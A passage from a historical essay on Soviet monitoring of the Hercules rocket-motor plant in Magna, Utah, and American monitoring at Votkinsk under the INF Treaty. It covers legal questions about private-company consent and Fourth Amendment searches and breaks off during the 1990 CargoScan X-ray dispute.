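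By the end, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency had taken over OSIA's work, including supplying the escorts. The monitoring had outlasted the Soviet Union, Hercules's ownership of the plant and OSIA itself. Few people at the gate in 2001 could have had any part in the 1987 agreement, but the arrangement still worked because the two sides had written so much of it down.

### The departure in 2001

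The inspections ended because the treaty's time limit expired, so neither side had to declare itself satisfied. The U.S. Department of State's *U.S.-Russia Sign Agreement To End Medium-Range Missile Inspections* (2000) announced that the parties had signed procedures for closing both sites in December 2000. The last full rotation took place on 4 May 2001. Interfax's *RF, US Military Observers Hold Last Rotation Under INF Treaty* (2001) reported that each side's team had 30 people and that Colonel Andrei Fedorchenko led the Russian one.

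Fielding expected many of the monitors to give up their places that month to Russian dignitaries who wanted to see the monitoring end. The plan was to lower the Russian flag at Magna on 28 May, sign a final monthly report, hold a ceremony and a banquet in West Jordan the next day, and fly home on 30 May. Alliant kept out of the celebrations, at least in public, and a company spokesman declined to comment.

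The Russians asked for help finding charities to take what they were leaving behind, and the Boy Scouts claimed some of it. The data collection centre and the two booths went into storage at Wendover, on Utah's western border. According to the web page *Russian Inspection Station*, they still contain the original Russian furniture and monitoring equipment. The page says the monitors also used the buildings under START, but that appears to be a mistake. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)* explains that Russia's right to monitor an American plant under START applied to a different site in Utah, and that Russia had not set up a post there when the right lapsed in April 2001.

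When the INF inspections ended, the Russian monitors all went home, but an American team stayed at Votkinsk because START gave it a separate right to monitor missile production there. This ended the reciprocal arrangement that had been the reason for the Soviet presence in Utah.

### Disputes and delays at Magna

The public record contains no suspected violation at Magna and no formal accusation against the plant. The disagreements it records were about equipment, construction and procedure.

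In July 1988 Samarin was meeting Szatkowski and the detachment's technical manager, Robert Erickson, every day to discuss how to inspect, where to put the equipment and what to build for housing. He was being polite when he said that month that American foresight had reduced the "everyday questions" to a minimum. Some of the issues they discussed took more than a year to settle, partly because OSIA had to clear its answers with other parts of the US government, which checked each one against the treaty and against the treatment of Americans at Votkinsk. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how their colleagues in Utah were faring, so the American commanders there regularly flew to Magna to find out when they were back in the United States.

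Later in the first year, the team chiefs dealt with smaller problems at weekly meetings, according to the Federation of American Scientists' account of that year. Larger ones went to the Special Verification Commission, where portal monitoring at the two plants was a major topic for the first 18 months. By June 1989, the Americans had still not finished the Soviet warehouse or paved the inspection area. Both jobs were under contract, and the official history mentions no Soviet protest about them.

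By the first anniversary of the inspections, each government had accused the other of about half a dozen minor violations of the treaty, most involving a stray training missile or launcher, the Los Angeles Times reported. One Soviet complaint concerned an old Pershing IA launcher that turned out to belong to West Germany, so the treaty didn't cover it. None of the cases the newspaper reported came from Magna. James Baker, the US secretary of state, told Congress that the administration was "satisfied there have been no violations", but he was speaking of Soviet conduct, and an equivalent statement about Hercules would have had to come from Moscow.

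According to the official history, the two sites ran smoothly in their second and third years, with one major exception, the X-ray dispute at Votkinsk in early 1990. An obvious way for the Soviet side to put pressure on Washington during that dispute was to make trouble at the gate in Utah, but there is no sign that it did.

The evidence is much better for the early years than for the later ones. Harahan's history, published in 1993, covers the portals in detail only up to 1991. The sources for the remaining decade are mainly short fact sheets, newspaper reports and speeches, nearly all of them American. If the team chiefs had settled a quarrel in 1996, there might well be no public record of it. A serious accusation would have been harder to keep secret, since officials in five countries were involved in the treaty and American critics of arms control were looking for reasons to attack it.

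The official totals of INF inspections do not fill the gap, and they contradict one another. The State Department's fact sheet of 16 May 2001 lists 851 inspections by the United States over the 13 years and 540 by the other side. Five days later Steven Steiner, the American representative on the Special Verification Commission, gave 540 for the United States and 311 for the others, in a speech published as the U.S. Department of State's *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Steiner's two numbers add up to 851, so the fact sheet's figure for the United States is probably the combined total, mislabeled.

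OSIA's figures support Steiner. The agency had counted 459 American inspections by June 1994, excluding continuous monitoring, and the treaty allowed only 80 more, for a total of at most 539. Its table also lists 279 Soviet and Russian inspections under "continuous monitoring", with no explanation of how the agency divided uninterrupted monitoring into separate inspections.

### How much thirteen quiet years can prove

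Hercules had given up the banned motors before the first monitors arrived, and American crews destroyed the last of the 234 Pershing IIs in May 1991. After that, a secret batch of motors from Magna would have been little use without new launchers, guidance systems and trained crews. The chance that anyone would try to smuggle out a motor was very low from the start.

It is hard to judge how good the monitors were from 13 years without a recorded violation. If nobody tried to ship a banned motor, the monitors would have found no violations however carefully they watched. To measure how often they would have caught a cheater, someone would have had to test them, for instance by sending out an undeclared dummy of the right size in a covered truck. Neither government is known to have done this.

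To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an observer in 1988 saw a one in a hundred chance that the United States would try to ship motors from Magna, and believed that the monitors would catch such an attempt nine times out of ten. After 13 years without an alarm, the observer should put the chance that an attempt had gone unnoticed at about one in a thousand. But this lower estimate depends on the observer's initial assumption about how reliably the monitors would catch an attempt. An observer who thought they had no chance of catching one would still put the chance at one in a hundred.

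The monitors may still have deterred violations. A government that knows inspectors are at the exit has less reason to try sending banned missiles through it, and successful deterrence leaves no violation to observe. But there was so little to deter at Magna that the uneventful years are weak evidence of deterrence too. Some later descriptions also overstated the monitors' task by extending it to production, which they could not check because they never went inside the plant. Samarin had spoken in 1988 only of what the plant shipped, but the State Department's fact sheet gave the purpose as ensuring that the inspected side "is not producing" banned missiles, and Fielding spoke of checking that the plant was no longer producing Pershings.

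Magna provides much stronger evidence on a different question, whether a busy private plant can keep working with foreign monitors at its gates. If traffic stayed at its 1988 level, between 270,000 and 340,000 vehicles left the fenced area while the monitors were there. Some carried large rocket motors, which the monitors had to measure one by one. Any of these checks could have led to a false accusation or a long standoff over a shipment, but no such case is on record. American intentions about the Pershing II don't explain that result, because a monitor could have wrongly suspected a permitted load, and Hercules shipped many loads that were awkward to check.

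Conditions at Magna were favourable for monitoring. The banned object was large, the treaty gave its dimensions, and the plant made no permitted product that the monitors were likely to confuse with it. They could usually settle a question with a tape measure while an escort watched. Lajoie had hoped that the American post at Votkinsk would in time become "a rather sleepy night watchman's activity", but the Soviet post in Utah seems to have come closer to that than Votkinsk did.

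## What the arrangement required of a private company

Hercules was not a party to the INF Treaty, in which the United States promised the Soviet Union a fence around the plant, a single portal and a view of the outgoing traffic. To keep those promises, the government needed the company to work inside the new fence, send its large shipments down a new road, tell officials in advance what they contained, and provide staff to accompany the monitors. Hercules did all of this, as did Alliant after it took over the plant, but it is much less clear whether Hercules had a choice.

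### How Hercules came to accept the monitors

In late November 1987, two weeks before Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, American officials were still proposing the plant at Longhorn, Texas, as the site for Soviet monitors. Longhorn was an Army ammunition plant, so the government could have received the monitors on its own property. When it agreed to Hercules instead, it made a promise it could keep only with a private company's help. There is no sign in the American record of the talks that any company had a say. The Americans even disagreed about what machinery was left at the Orlando plant, though Martin Marietta could have told them.

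In the official history on the Federation of American Scientists' site, Joseph Harahan calls the Hercules plant "a private industrial plant", but he does not record who owned the land and buildings. Some American arms makers worked in factories they owned and others in factories that belonged to the armed forces. The government could let the monitors stand beside the portal road if it owned that ground, but if Hercules owned it, the government needed the company's permission, a lease or purchase, or some legal power to insist.

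Harahan does not describe a contract in which Hercules consented to the monitoring, either. There were probably written agreements, since OSIA's small staff at Magna included contract specialists, but those agreements may have covered only construction. Planning for the portals took place partly "between the federal government and private contractors", according to the Federation of American Scientists' chapter on the preparations. That shows that the two sides worked together, but not that the company could have refused.

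The government could have invoked the INF Treaty against an unwilling company, because the US Constitution makes a ratified treaty part of the law of the land. But the treaty's wording imposed duties on the two governments, and it is uncertain whether a court would have enforced it against a company without a further act of Congress. Congress later passed a law that made it illegal to obstruct an authorised inspection of a chemical plant. The official history mentions nothing similar for Hercules.

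The company had a strong commercial reason to agree in any case. The Bacchus Works made rocket motors for the MX, Trident and Midgetman nuclear missiles, and the buyer of those missiles was the US government, which had promised the Soviets access. A company in that position may have little choice about consenting, even if its consent is legally valid.

Hercules does not seem to have been pleased. On 1 June 1988, the day the treaty took effect, the *Washington Post* ran a story under the headline "Missile Maker Unhappy That Russians Are Coming". When Lajoie visited three weeks later, he spoke of the company's "cooperation". Harahan does not explain his phrase "after a difficult start". It may refer to reluctance at Hercules, to the tight schedule, or to both. OSIA did not exist until the middle of January, and the monitors were due at the beginning of July. Lajoie called the months of preparation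 "hectic", which fits the schedule explanation better.

### The work and the bill

The monitors' corner of the site grew to four buildings: a Soviet warehouse, the Soviet data collection centre, an American inspection building, and the shelter for examining vehicles. Crews first had to grade the ground, lay foundations, and bring in sewage pipes and electricity. Coordination with the plant was one of the first subjects the Soviet team raised with Szatkowski, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

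The government evidently paid for some of this. OSIA contracted for the warehouse and the paving, and Harahan attributes the portal road to "the United States". It is less clear who paid for the fence. Harahan writes only that Szatkowski worked with Hercules "to initiate construction" of it, which leaves open whether the company built it, paid for it, or both. It seems unlikely that a defence contractor would have spent its own money on two miles of double fence for a treaty it had not asked for, but there is no published invoice to confirm who paid.

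The treaty required the inspecting party to pay for its monitors' permanent housing, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so the West Jordan complex was a Soviet expense. Such a rule divides costs between the two governments and leaves each to settle with its own companies, so a contractor that wanted its money back had to seek it from the US government.

General Dynamics' Convair division in San Diego received short-notice Soviet inspections under the same treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment* reported that the Defense Department reimbursed the company for its costs after each visit. About 100 Soviets, American officials and company employees took part in an inspection, which could last more than 32 hours. The company had four hours' warning to open a group of trailers in a car park, and a cook from another Convair site made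 up to four meals a day.

George Roos, the Convair vice-president who planned the visits, took Russian lessons and a course on the treaty, and sent several key employees to a Washington think tank to study Soviet affairs. He feared that one diplomatic incident would leave the company "in the soup". He decided to treat the inspectors as distinguished guests and gave them swordfish, fresh fruit and San Diego Zoo T-shirts, but the company refused their request for vodka. The first inspection fell on a holiday weekend, when few people were at work. Production continued during the second and third.

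The Defense Department presumably treated Hercules in a similar way. But General Dynamics could add up the meals and overtime for a visit that ended the next day, while Hercules had monitors at the plant all the time. Much of its expense would have come from small, recurring things, such as an employee's time with the monitors, a call to announce a shipment, or a driver waiting at a red light. Nobody published the real delays, but if the 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week were delayed by an average of two minutes, they would have waited a total of about 15 hours a week. A company can absorb such costs, or recover them through the prices on its government contracts, without billing separately for the treaty.

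Hercules managers also had to give the project their attention while the plant had rocket motors to deliver. The Federation of American Scientists says that for nearly seven months Congress, senior officials and journalists all wanted to know how the preparations were going.

### Protecting secrets

Hercules's first protection was that the monitors could not enter the plant. They could not see the work inside its buildings, such as mixing propellant or winding a motor casing. The fence was chain-link, though, so a monitor on patrol could see the outsides of the buildings and anything workers left in the open.

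OSIA and Hercules also trained all employees and senior managers on the treaty and on security precautions. The official history does not describe the lessons, but the need for them is clear. The escorts, who were always on site, could not steer a monitor away from a sensitive object that workers had left beside the gate, and a truck driver who chatted about the next delivery could reveal more than a measurement would.

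These precautions could not hide everything, because the treaty entitled the Soviets to some information about permitted motors. When a motor for one of the long-range missiles left through the portal, the Soviets learned its outer size and the date. Over several years, an analyst could have used these records to estimate how fast the plant was producing these motors.

Early in 1988, Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, while the United States would send hired technicians. He was also concerned about other defence companies within the monitors' travel radius, according to the Deseret News. A fence around Hercules could not protect those companies, which had not prepared for Soviet visitors and had no OSIA detachment at the gate.

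Hatch was partly right about the technicians. Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk came from a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that the two officers who took turns leading the American team, Englund and Connell, had both served as military attachés in Moscow, a job that includes gathering information about the host country's armed forces. The Soviet Union probably also chose some people who knew what to look for.

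American counterintelligence officers shared the worry. After the first Soviet visit to the Convair plant in July 1988, one official told the Los Angeles Times (*Increase in Espionage Feared*) that FBI agents would be "hanging from the rafters" whenever the inspectors came. He expected the ten inspectors to be among the KGB's best. David Szady, an FBI specialist on Soviet spying in San Francisco, thought warmer relations had made things "a little easier for somebody who wants to spy".

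The same article gives a reason to doubt that arms inspectors were the main danger. The Soviet Union had found many ways to learn about American weapons without stationing inspectors at a factory. According to a CIA booklet based partly on information from a French agent inside the KGB, Soviet intelligence services collected 60 to 70 percent of the Western technical material they sought in the late 1970s and early 1980s. About 90 percent of what they got was unclassified, and much of it came from government or trade publications.

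Magna was also a poor post for a spy who needed to meet people in secret. The FBI knew who the monitors were, and the monitors travelled with escorts, could not visit private homes, and usually went home after a month or two. A monitor with a trained eye could still have learned something from an ordinary working day, and he might have met an engineer worth approaching later at a social event. The arrangement probably suited careful observation much better than recruiting agents or stealing documents.

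There is no public evidence that a monitor spied on Hercules or on any other company in Utah. When the monitors left in 2001, the Deseret News recalled Hatch's warning but reported no incident, and Hatch told the paper that the monitoring had shown that verification was "the ultimate measure of any treaty". His change of tone is mildly reassuring, since he would have had reason to mention a scandal that proved him right. But the lack of a public case doesn't rule out spying, because the United States could have rejected a name on the Soviet list without giving a reason, or removed a monitor without a trial or an announcement.

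### What the Fourth Amendment allows

The government could try to manage the risk of spying, but the Constitution limited what it could promise. The Fourth Amendment protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches, and a search without a judge's warrant is normally unreasonable unless the owner consents or another exception applies. The Justice Department's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons* (1996), a statement to a Senate subcommittee by the senior government lawyer Richard Shiffrin, summarises the rules for businesses.

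In *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment protects commercial premises, after the owner of a locked warehouse refused to let a fire inspector in without a warrant. A business can expect less privacy than a home, however. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical firm in Idaho, but did not need evidence that the firm had broken the law. They only had to show that they had chosen the firm under reasonable standards set by law or by the agency. This is called an administrative warrant, and it is much easier to get than a criminal one.

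A third case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), concerned a scrapyard in a closely regulated trade. The Court found that owners in such industries have especially little expectation of privacy and that officials may sometimes search without a warrant. The law authorizing the search must still substitute for a warrant by making clear to the owner what the search may cover and by limiting the inspectors' discretion.

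In *Arms Control Inspection*, published the year the monitoring began, the law professor David Koplow (1988) applied this body of law to treaties. He argued that the United States could lawfully carry out many of the inspections that arms-control experts had in mind, but that it would need a warrant for some and could not carry out others at all. He urged negotiators to let the Fourth Amendment shape their proposals from the beginning. If the United States signed a treaty and its courts then blocked the inspections, it would have to violate either the treaty or its own law.

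An agreement with a foreign government does not free the United States from its own Bill of Rights, even though courts usually leave foreign policy to the president and Congress. *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, a 1991 article by the lawyer Burrus Carnahan, argues that the Supreme Court should have settled the question in the 1950s. The government had agreed with its allies that American courts-martial abroad could try civilians as well as soldiers, and in a series of cases the Court put constitutional limits on those trials.

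### Watching a gate and opening a truck

Most of what the monitors did at Magna probably was not a search, because they stood outside a fence and watched vehicles come out. The closest precedent is *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), in which the Supreme Court held that federal environmental officials had not searched a chemical plant by observing it from an aircraft. The Court added that Dow did have a reasonable expectation of privacy "within the interior of its covered buildings". A monitor can count trucks at the exit without entering that area, unlike an inspector who walks through the factory.

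The comparison with the Dow case is weak in one respect, because the aircraft in that case flew through airspace open to the public, while the monitors had buildings on the ground beside the plant. If Hercules owned that ground, the government needed a right to use it. A company with no constitutional objection to being observed might still object to having monitors on its land.

Opening a vehicle is harder to defend as mere watching. A covered crate on a truck is an "effect" in the amendment's sense, and anyone who lifts the cover is looking at something the owner had closed. It makes little difference whether the monitor or an American escort lifts it, because the escort works for the government and acts to fulfil its treaty. The crate might also belong to a supplier or a haulage firm, whose rights Hercules could not necessarily sign away.

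The size limits helped here, because they kept the monitors out of vehicles too small to hold what they were looking for. They also restrained the monitors in roughly the way *Burger* requires. Hercules knew which vehicles the monitors could inspect and what they were looking for, and the monitors could not search a small van on a hunch. The negotiators presumably chose these limits for military and commercial reasons, but the limits would also have helped a government lawyer in court.

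The lawyer could also have argued that Hercules was part of a closely regulated industry, because making rocket motors is dangerous and is done under government contracts and secrecy rules. The argument is good but not certain, because explosives are regulated to keep people safe, and a judge might have questioned whether such rules also prepare an owner for inspection by a foreign army.

Above all, the government could rely on consent, which would make a warrant unnecessary and the finer distinctions irrelevant. Carnahan mentions a proposal to make such consent routine by requiring federal contractors to accept treaty inspections in advance. There is no evidence that Hercules had signed such a clause, but its dependence on government orders may have had much the same effect.

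### The law for chemical plants

The United States could not count on that kind of dependence when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide treaty that bans making or keeping chemical weapons. The convention covers a huge number of private businesses because many ordinary products use chemicals that can also go into weapons. Carnahan estimated that systematic inspections might reach thousands of American sites, and that as many as 50,000 might reasonably face a "challenge" inspection, which another country can demand if it suspects a violation. He thought that with so many owners, one was bound to refuse eventually.

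In October 1998, Congress passed a law that covers what happens when a company refuses an inspection. Under *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, the government must first ask the owner or operator for consent, which they may withhold "for any reason or no reason". If they refuse a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. It gives a judge a sworn statement that the convention is in force, that the site is subject to routine inspection, and that the international inspectorate selected it by the proper procedure. For most industrial sites, the statement must also show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection so far that year. If the statement covers all these points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. The owner takes part in the hearing only if the government requests it.

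The rule for a challenge inspection is much stricter. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken or is breaking the law. An accusation from another country is not automatically enough. Once the government has a valid warrant, the owner can no longer legally refuse, because the law forbids wilfully blocking an authorised inspection.

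The Justice Department had defended an earlier version of this scheme in 1996. Shiffrin expected most owners to consent, since the chemical industry's association supported the convention. He argued that the government could get administrative warrants for the rest, because the industry already worked under several major environmental laws and companies that declared their chemicals would know that inspectors might come. Some undeclared sites would require a criminal warrant. If the government lacked the evidence to get one, the inspection would not take place, but the United States would still be in compliance, because the convention lets a country take account of its constitutional rules on searches.

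That answer respects the Constitution but leaves a gap in the convention's enforcement. Someone who made nerve gas in an undeclared warehouse could refuse entry, and the inspectors would have to stay outside unless the government already had good evidence against him. Congress widened this gap. Under the 1996 version, an administrative warrant would have been enough for a challenge inspection at a declared plant, but the 1998 law requires a criminal warrant at any site where the owner refuses. Congress also let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security.

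Unless the convention requires it, the law bars inspectors from examining vehicles entering a plant, people going in or out, or personal cars leaving. It does not exempt departing trucks. Like the arrangement at Magna, the law therefore focuses on goods leaving the plant, where a banned product would have to appear, and spares the company most checks on its staff and deliveries.

In other respects, the chemical law would have suited Hercules poorly. Each warrant must state the earliest start and latest finish of one inspection, while the Soviet monitors arrived in 1988 with a right to stay for up to 13 years. A judge could perhaps have renewed a warrant repeatedly, but the law was written for temporary visits and limits their number and length. Continuous monitoring depends much more than such visits do on the owner's consent or a separate law written for it.

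The bill that Shiffrin described also gave chemical companies a role that Hercules is not known to have had. The government can agree with the international inspectorate on how to inspect a particular plant, and the bill gave the plant's owner a right to help prepare that agreement and observe the negotiations, as far as practicable. Shiffrin expected this to make owners more willing to consent.

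### Foreign inspectors and federal power

Warrants did not satisfy every critic of the chemical convention. John Yoo, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, objected to the inspectors themselves under the Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law. Yoo argued that the international inspectors would choose American sites, enter them and examine their contents, but no American official had appointed them or could dismiss them. His Senate testimony appeared in *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), published by the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

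Yoo and the Justice Department disagreed even about what the 1996 bill required. Shiffrin told the Senate that inspectors would need consent or a warrant to enter, except in an emergency. Yoo read the bill as making the warrant optional. The 1998 law settled this by requiring a warrant when an owner refuses consent. This was close to what Yoo had recommended for the choice of sites, but he had also insisted that a judge be free to deny the warrant. Under the law, a judge "shall promptly issue" a warrant when the paperwork is complete, which gives judges less freedom than he wanted.

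There were two possible ways to meet his objection to foreigners doing the searching. American officials could handle the objects and documents while the inspectors watched and advised, or the government could appoint the inspectors as American officers. The second would have been almost absurd at Magna, because the Constitution forbids federal officers to hold a post under a foreign state without the consent of Congress, and men like Colonel Samarin were serving officers of the Soviet armed forces.

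The first cure resembles what happened at the portal. The American side had to show that a large crate was harmless, and escorts certified the monitors' measurements. The Soviets did control the traffic light, so foreign officers could tell an American truck driver to wait. That probably did not amount to significant federal authority, because they could not seize the cargo, enter the plant or punish anyone. Yoo's argument is much stronger against an inspector who roams through a factory than against one who measures cargo at the gate. It is also one scholar's reading of the clause, and the Senate approved the chemical convention in 1997 despite it.

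### If a secret had leaked

A company that admits inspectors also needs to know what happens if one of them takes a valuable secret home. Carnahan analyzed this problem for the chemical industry, and most of his reasoning fits Hercules. If a monitor had learned something about a new motor and a similar design had later appeared in a Soviet factory, Hercules could not have relied on a prosecution, because the monitor had immunity and only Moscow could waive it. By then he would probably have left Utah, and his own government might have regarded him as a hero.

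Hercules could have tried to sue the Soviet Union under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which allows some claims against foreign states for loss of property in the United States. But the company would have had to prove where the Soviet engineers got the idea, and a court might have decided that the damage happened abroad, where they used it. The act also protects a government's discretionary decisions. Even filing the case could have embarrassed Washington during other arms negotiations.

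A claim against the US government would have had a stronger legal basis. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Hercules could have argued that the government had given up the company's secrets in exchange for access to Votkinsk. The government would have had a good defense if a monitor had broken the rules, because it could have blamed the theft on him, but a weaker one if he had only reported what the treaty allowed him to see.

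Carnahan thought that lawsuits were too slow and uncertain to reassure companies, and suggested that Congress set up a simple claims office instead. He also cited as a model how NATO countries handle damage by visiting troops. The host government pays its own citizens under its own law, and the visitors' government repays 75 percent. Because the host pays the remaining quarter, it has a reason not to be too generous. There is no sign that Hercules had any similar protection.

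### Questions that no court decided

No public record shows that Hercules ever went to court over the monitoring. No judge therefore ruled on whether the government could have put the monitors there against the company's will, or whether it would have needed a warrant to open a truck. The courts also never decided whether the portal occupied private land for which the government owed payment, whether Hercules could have claimed compensation for a leaked secret, or whether the Soviet officers at the gate were exercising federal power.

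In court, the government would probably have done well on just watching traffic, given the Dow decision, and on federal power, given how little the monitors could do on their own. Its position was weaker on opening closed cargo without the owner's consent. It was also weaker on using company land, if it was company land, although the likely remedy there was money rather than an order to send the monitors home. These are guesses, because nobody brought such cases. Hercules might have forced an answer in the spring of 1988 by refusing to build behind the fence, but it made nuclear missile motors and had only one government to sell them to.

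## American monitors at Votkinsk and the X-ray dispute of 1990

The Soviet state owned the Votkinsk plant and had already promised to admit foreign monitors, so the plant never had to decide whether to accept them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Anatoly Tomilov represented both the defence-industry ministry and the plant when Colonel Englund and his deputy met Soviet officials in July 1988. Nobody at Magna represented both the government and the plant, since OSIA and Hercules were separate organisations with separate interests.

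Votkinsk was an assembly plant. Lajoie explained that other factories sent it rocket motors, canisters and other parts, and its workers put them together. The finished missiles left in closed canisters.

### Living at the gate

The American compound covered about two and a half acres and stood 50 yards in front of the plant's main exit, beside the road and the railway line. At first nobody could live there, so the monitors stayed at a hotel in the city, and Soviet escorts bused them 15 kilometres to the plant for each shift. On their first day they began patrolling the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter, which was about one and a half times as long as the fence at Magna.

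During the first year, Soviet engineers built three two-storey dormitories, an office building, a warehouse and a sauna, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The furniture and equipment came from the United States. In January 1989 the US Air Force sent ten cargo flights to Izhevsk, the nearest large city. It was 38 degrees below zero Fahrenheit there, and Soviet crews helped unload the cargo.

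Five OSIA officers supervised the post and dealt with the Soviet side. Up to 23 other monitors worked for Hughes Technical Services, the contractor that ran and maintained the equipment. They included engineers, electronics technicians, linguists, physician assistants and chefs. The first of them arrived in mid-August 1988 and finished training on site by mid-September. Colonel Connell told the *Boston Globe* that he was "paid to be skeptical" and that it was up to the Soviets to prove him wrong.

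In the early weeks, a duty officer and three inspectors watched the portal on each shift, and American policy required monitors to work in pairs. Later the team's nurse, Phyllis Sanders, also took turns. She had worked in a trauma centre in Oakland, California, and came to Votkinsk in February 1991. In a letter reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, she describes working 12-hour shifts several times a week in a small metal building full of monitoring equipment. Many of her medical cases were sports injuries.

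Sanders wrote that the monitors had to request each outing from the compound 24 hours ahead, and that the Soviets refused as often as they agreed. Escorts went with the monitors, who had to keep to the stated place and activity. She still called her time there "the adventure of all adventures", and recalled dinners at a dacha with American generals and an Easter service that lasted more than two hours.

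Relations between the Americans and their hosts were sometimes warm. The Soviet Defence Ministry had hired a group of young women with language degrees to work at the portal, and most of the Americans were men. At least six marriages followed, according to The Moscow Times, and some people joked that INF stood for "International Nuptial Foundation".

### Measuring a stage inside a closed canister

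The planners had wanted machines to do most of the checking. According to Scott Ritter, a former Marine Corps intelligence officer in the five-person party that prepared for the first team's arrival, the monitors were supposed to respond to "go-no go" signals from scales, infrared sensors and an X-ray machine (*A Nuclear Weapons Treaty Died Today*, 2019). In July 1988 they had clipboards and tape measures instead, and installing the control centre took nearly ten months. The rail scales, which were meant to distinguish empty railcars from loaded ones, were the first equipment to be abandoned, because they were too complicated and too hard to maintain.

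Whenever a missile railcar came out, the monitors climbed in and measured the canister. The measurements could show that the canister was the right size for an SS-25, but not that it held one. Up to eight times a year, the monitors could have the front of a canister opened, but Lajoie said it was hard to see past the third stage. The Americans were worried about the second stage, which Lajoie described as within six inches of the SS-20's, though the treaty's data put the difference at nearly eight.

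A view from the front was still useful, because the SS-20 had no third stage. But Lajoie was concerned about an SS-20 inside a sleeve made to look like an SS-25, and a convincing sleeve might have included a false third stage. The Americans were negotiating for an instrument that they could slide into an open canister to measure the second stage. CargoScan would measure that stage without opening the canister, and on every missile instead of eight a year.

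To scan a missile, a monitor attached the railcar to a cable, which pulled it through the CargoScan building and past an X-ray machine. The beam had an energy of nine million electron volts, about sixty times that of a hospital X-ray machine, because it had to pass through the railcar, the canister and part of the missile. The operators then measured the length and diameter of the second stage.

No public account describes the image they saw, but the method was probably simple. Solid propellant absorbs more X-rays than the lighter structure between two stages, so the beam that got through would change in strength at each end of a stage. The operators could work out the stage's length from how far the cable had moved the railcar between those changes. To distinguish 3.07 metres from 2.87, they needed to be accurate only to within about ten centimetres.

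The Soviets had reason to keep the image that crude. The rules allowed CargoScan to view only a "slice" of the missile, the Los Angeles Times reported in June 1989. But depending on its power and the area it covered, such a machine could have revealed details of the rocket motor, including the composition of the propellant, and the SS-25 was among the most modern Soviet missiles. Protecting those details therefore depended on how the Americans set up the machine and what they did with the images, which the Soviets could not check by looking at the building.

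### Why the machine was late

CargoScan did not exist when Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty. An engineering company called ASEC helped to develop and test it while working for the US Air Force at Sandia National Laboratory, according to *Design and implementation of three-month intensive cargo inspection test* (Volberding, Reiter and Khan, 1995). Engineers later installed a direct descendant at the port of Tacoma, Washington, to inspect cargo. A new machine of this size, for use deep inside the Soviet Union, was bound to take time.

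Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican who opposed the treaty, complained that the X-ray machine should have been at Votkinsk by December 1988. It was still in the United States at the end of the first treaty year. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had yet to approve the technical documents, and Soviet engineers had yet to finish the buildings. The Americans then had to deliver and test the machine, and the Soviets had to approve the equipment and operating procedures before anyone could scan a missile.

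The Soviets had asked for extensive test results, which also caused delays. American officials privately told the Los Angeles Times that these requests were reasonable, because they were meant to ensure the machine collected only what the treaty allowed. The officials may also have been thinking of American interests, since the Soviet Union had not yet given up its equal right to put an X-ray machine at Hercules.

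Work on CargoScan sped up in the summer and autumn of 1989. The Soviets had already laid the foundation and built a railway spur and a shielding wall, and by mid-November all the modules were in place, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Americans installed the X-ray source in January 1990, after the two governments had signed the Memorandum of Agreement. American experts tested it and pronounced it ready, and in February the United States declared CargoScan operational.

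The Soviet Union did not accept this. The official history lists Soviet approval of the procedures as a step that had to come before scanning, so the Soviet position had more support than the history's account of the following weeks suggests. The Americans believed the treaty and the new memorandum already gave them all the permission they needed.

### The railcar of 1 March

In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about the storage of images on magnetic tape, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Tape storage was probably the most sensitive issue, because analysts in Washington could study a stored image for as long as they liked and look for more than the length of a stage. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, who had returned that month for a second term as American commander, answered the objections one by one, but the Soviets remained unconvinced.

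On Thursday 1 March, the Soviets declared that a railcar with a missile was about to leave. Justin Lifflander, one of the American monitors, recalled in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (The Moscow Times, 2015) that the lights briefly failed while he and his colleagues were squeezing along the canister to measure it. He stood in the dark, wondering whether the diplomats would find a compromise.

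The measurements showed that the railcar held a missile, and Peterson asked to scan it. The Soviets would not move the railcar into the CargoScan area. The White House asked the Kremlin for a pause, according to Lifflander, and the two sides agreed to put the railcar in a temperature-controlled inspection building inside the American compound. The missile could stay there safely while the Americans made sure that nobody changed anything inside the canister.

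It stayed there for eight days. Americans and Soviets watched it together, and Lifflander recalled that the Soviet guards put their weapons on the floor while everyone tossed a foam football around. *Washington Post* columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote that the guards had drawn pistols on unarmed technicians. Lifflander denied this, writing that the two soldiers who accompanied every missile carried rifles and never pointed them at anyone. He was there, though he was also writing in praise of the treaty.

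The plant was due to deliver a missile, and the Defence Ministry had warned that it would fine the plant for delays. During the wait, Soviet officials told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, only half joking, whether the Americans would help pay. Almost everyone in Votkinsk depended on the plant for a living.

### The departures of 9 March

On the evening of Friday 9 March, plant officials announced that they would take the railcar out of the American area immediately and that more railcars would leave without being scanned. Peterson declared that the Soviet Union had denied the United States a treaty right. He had the monitors take photographs, and the Soviets opened the canister at his request.

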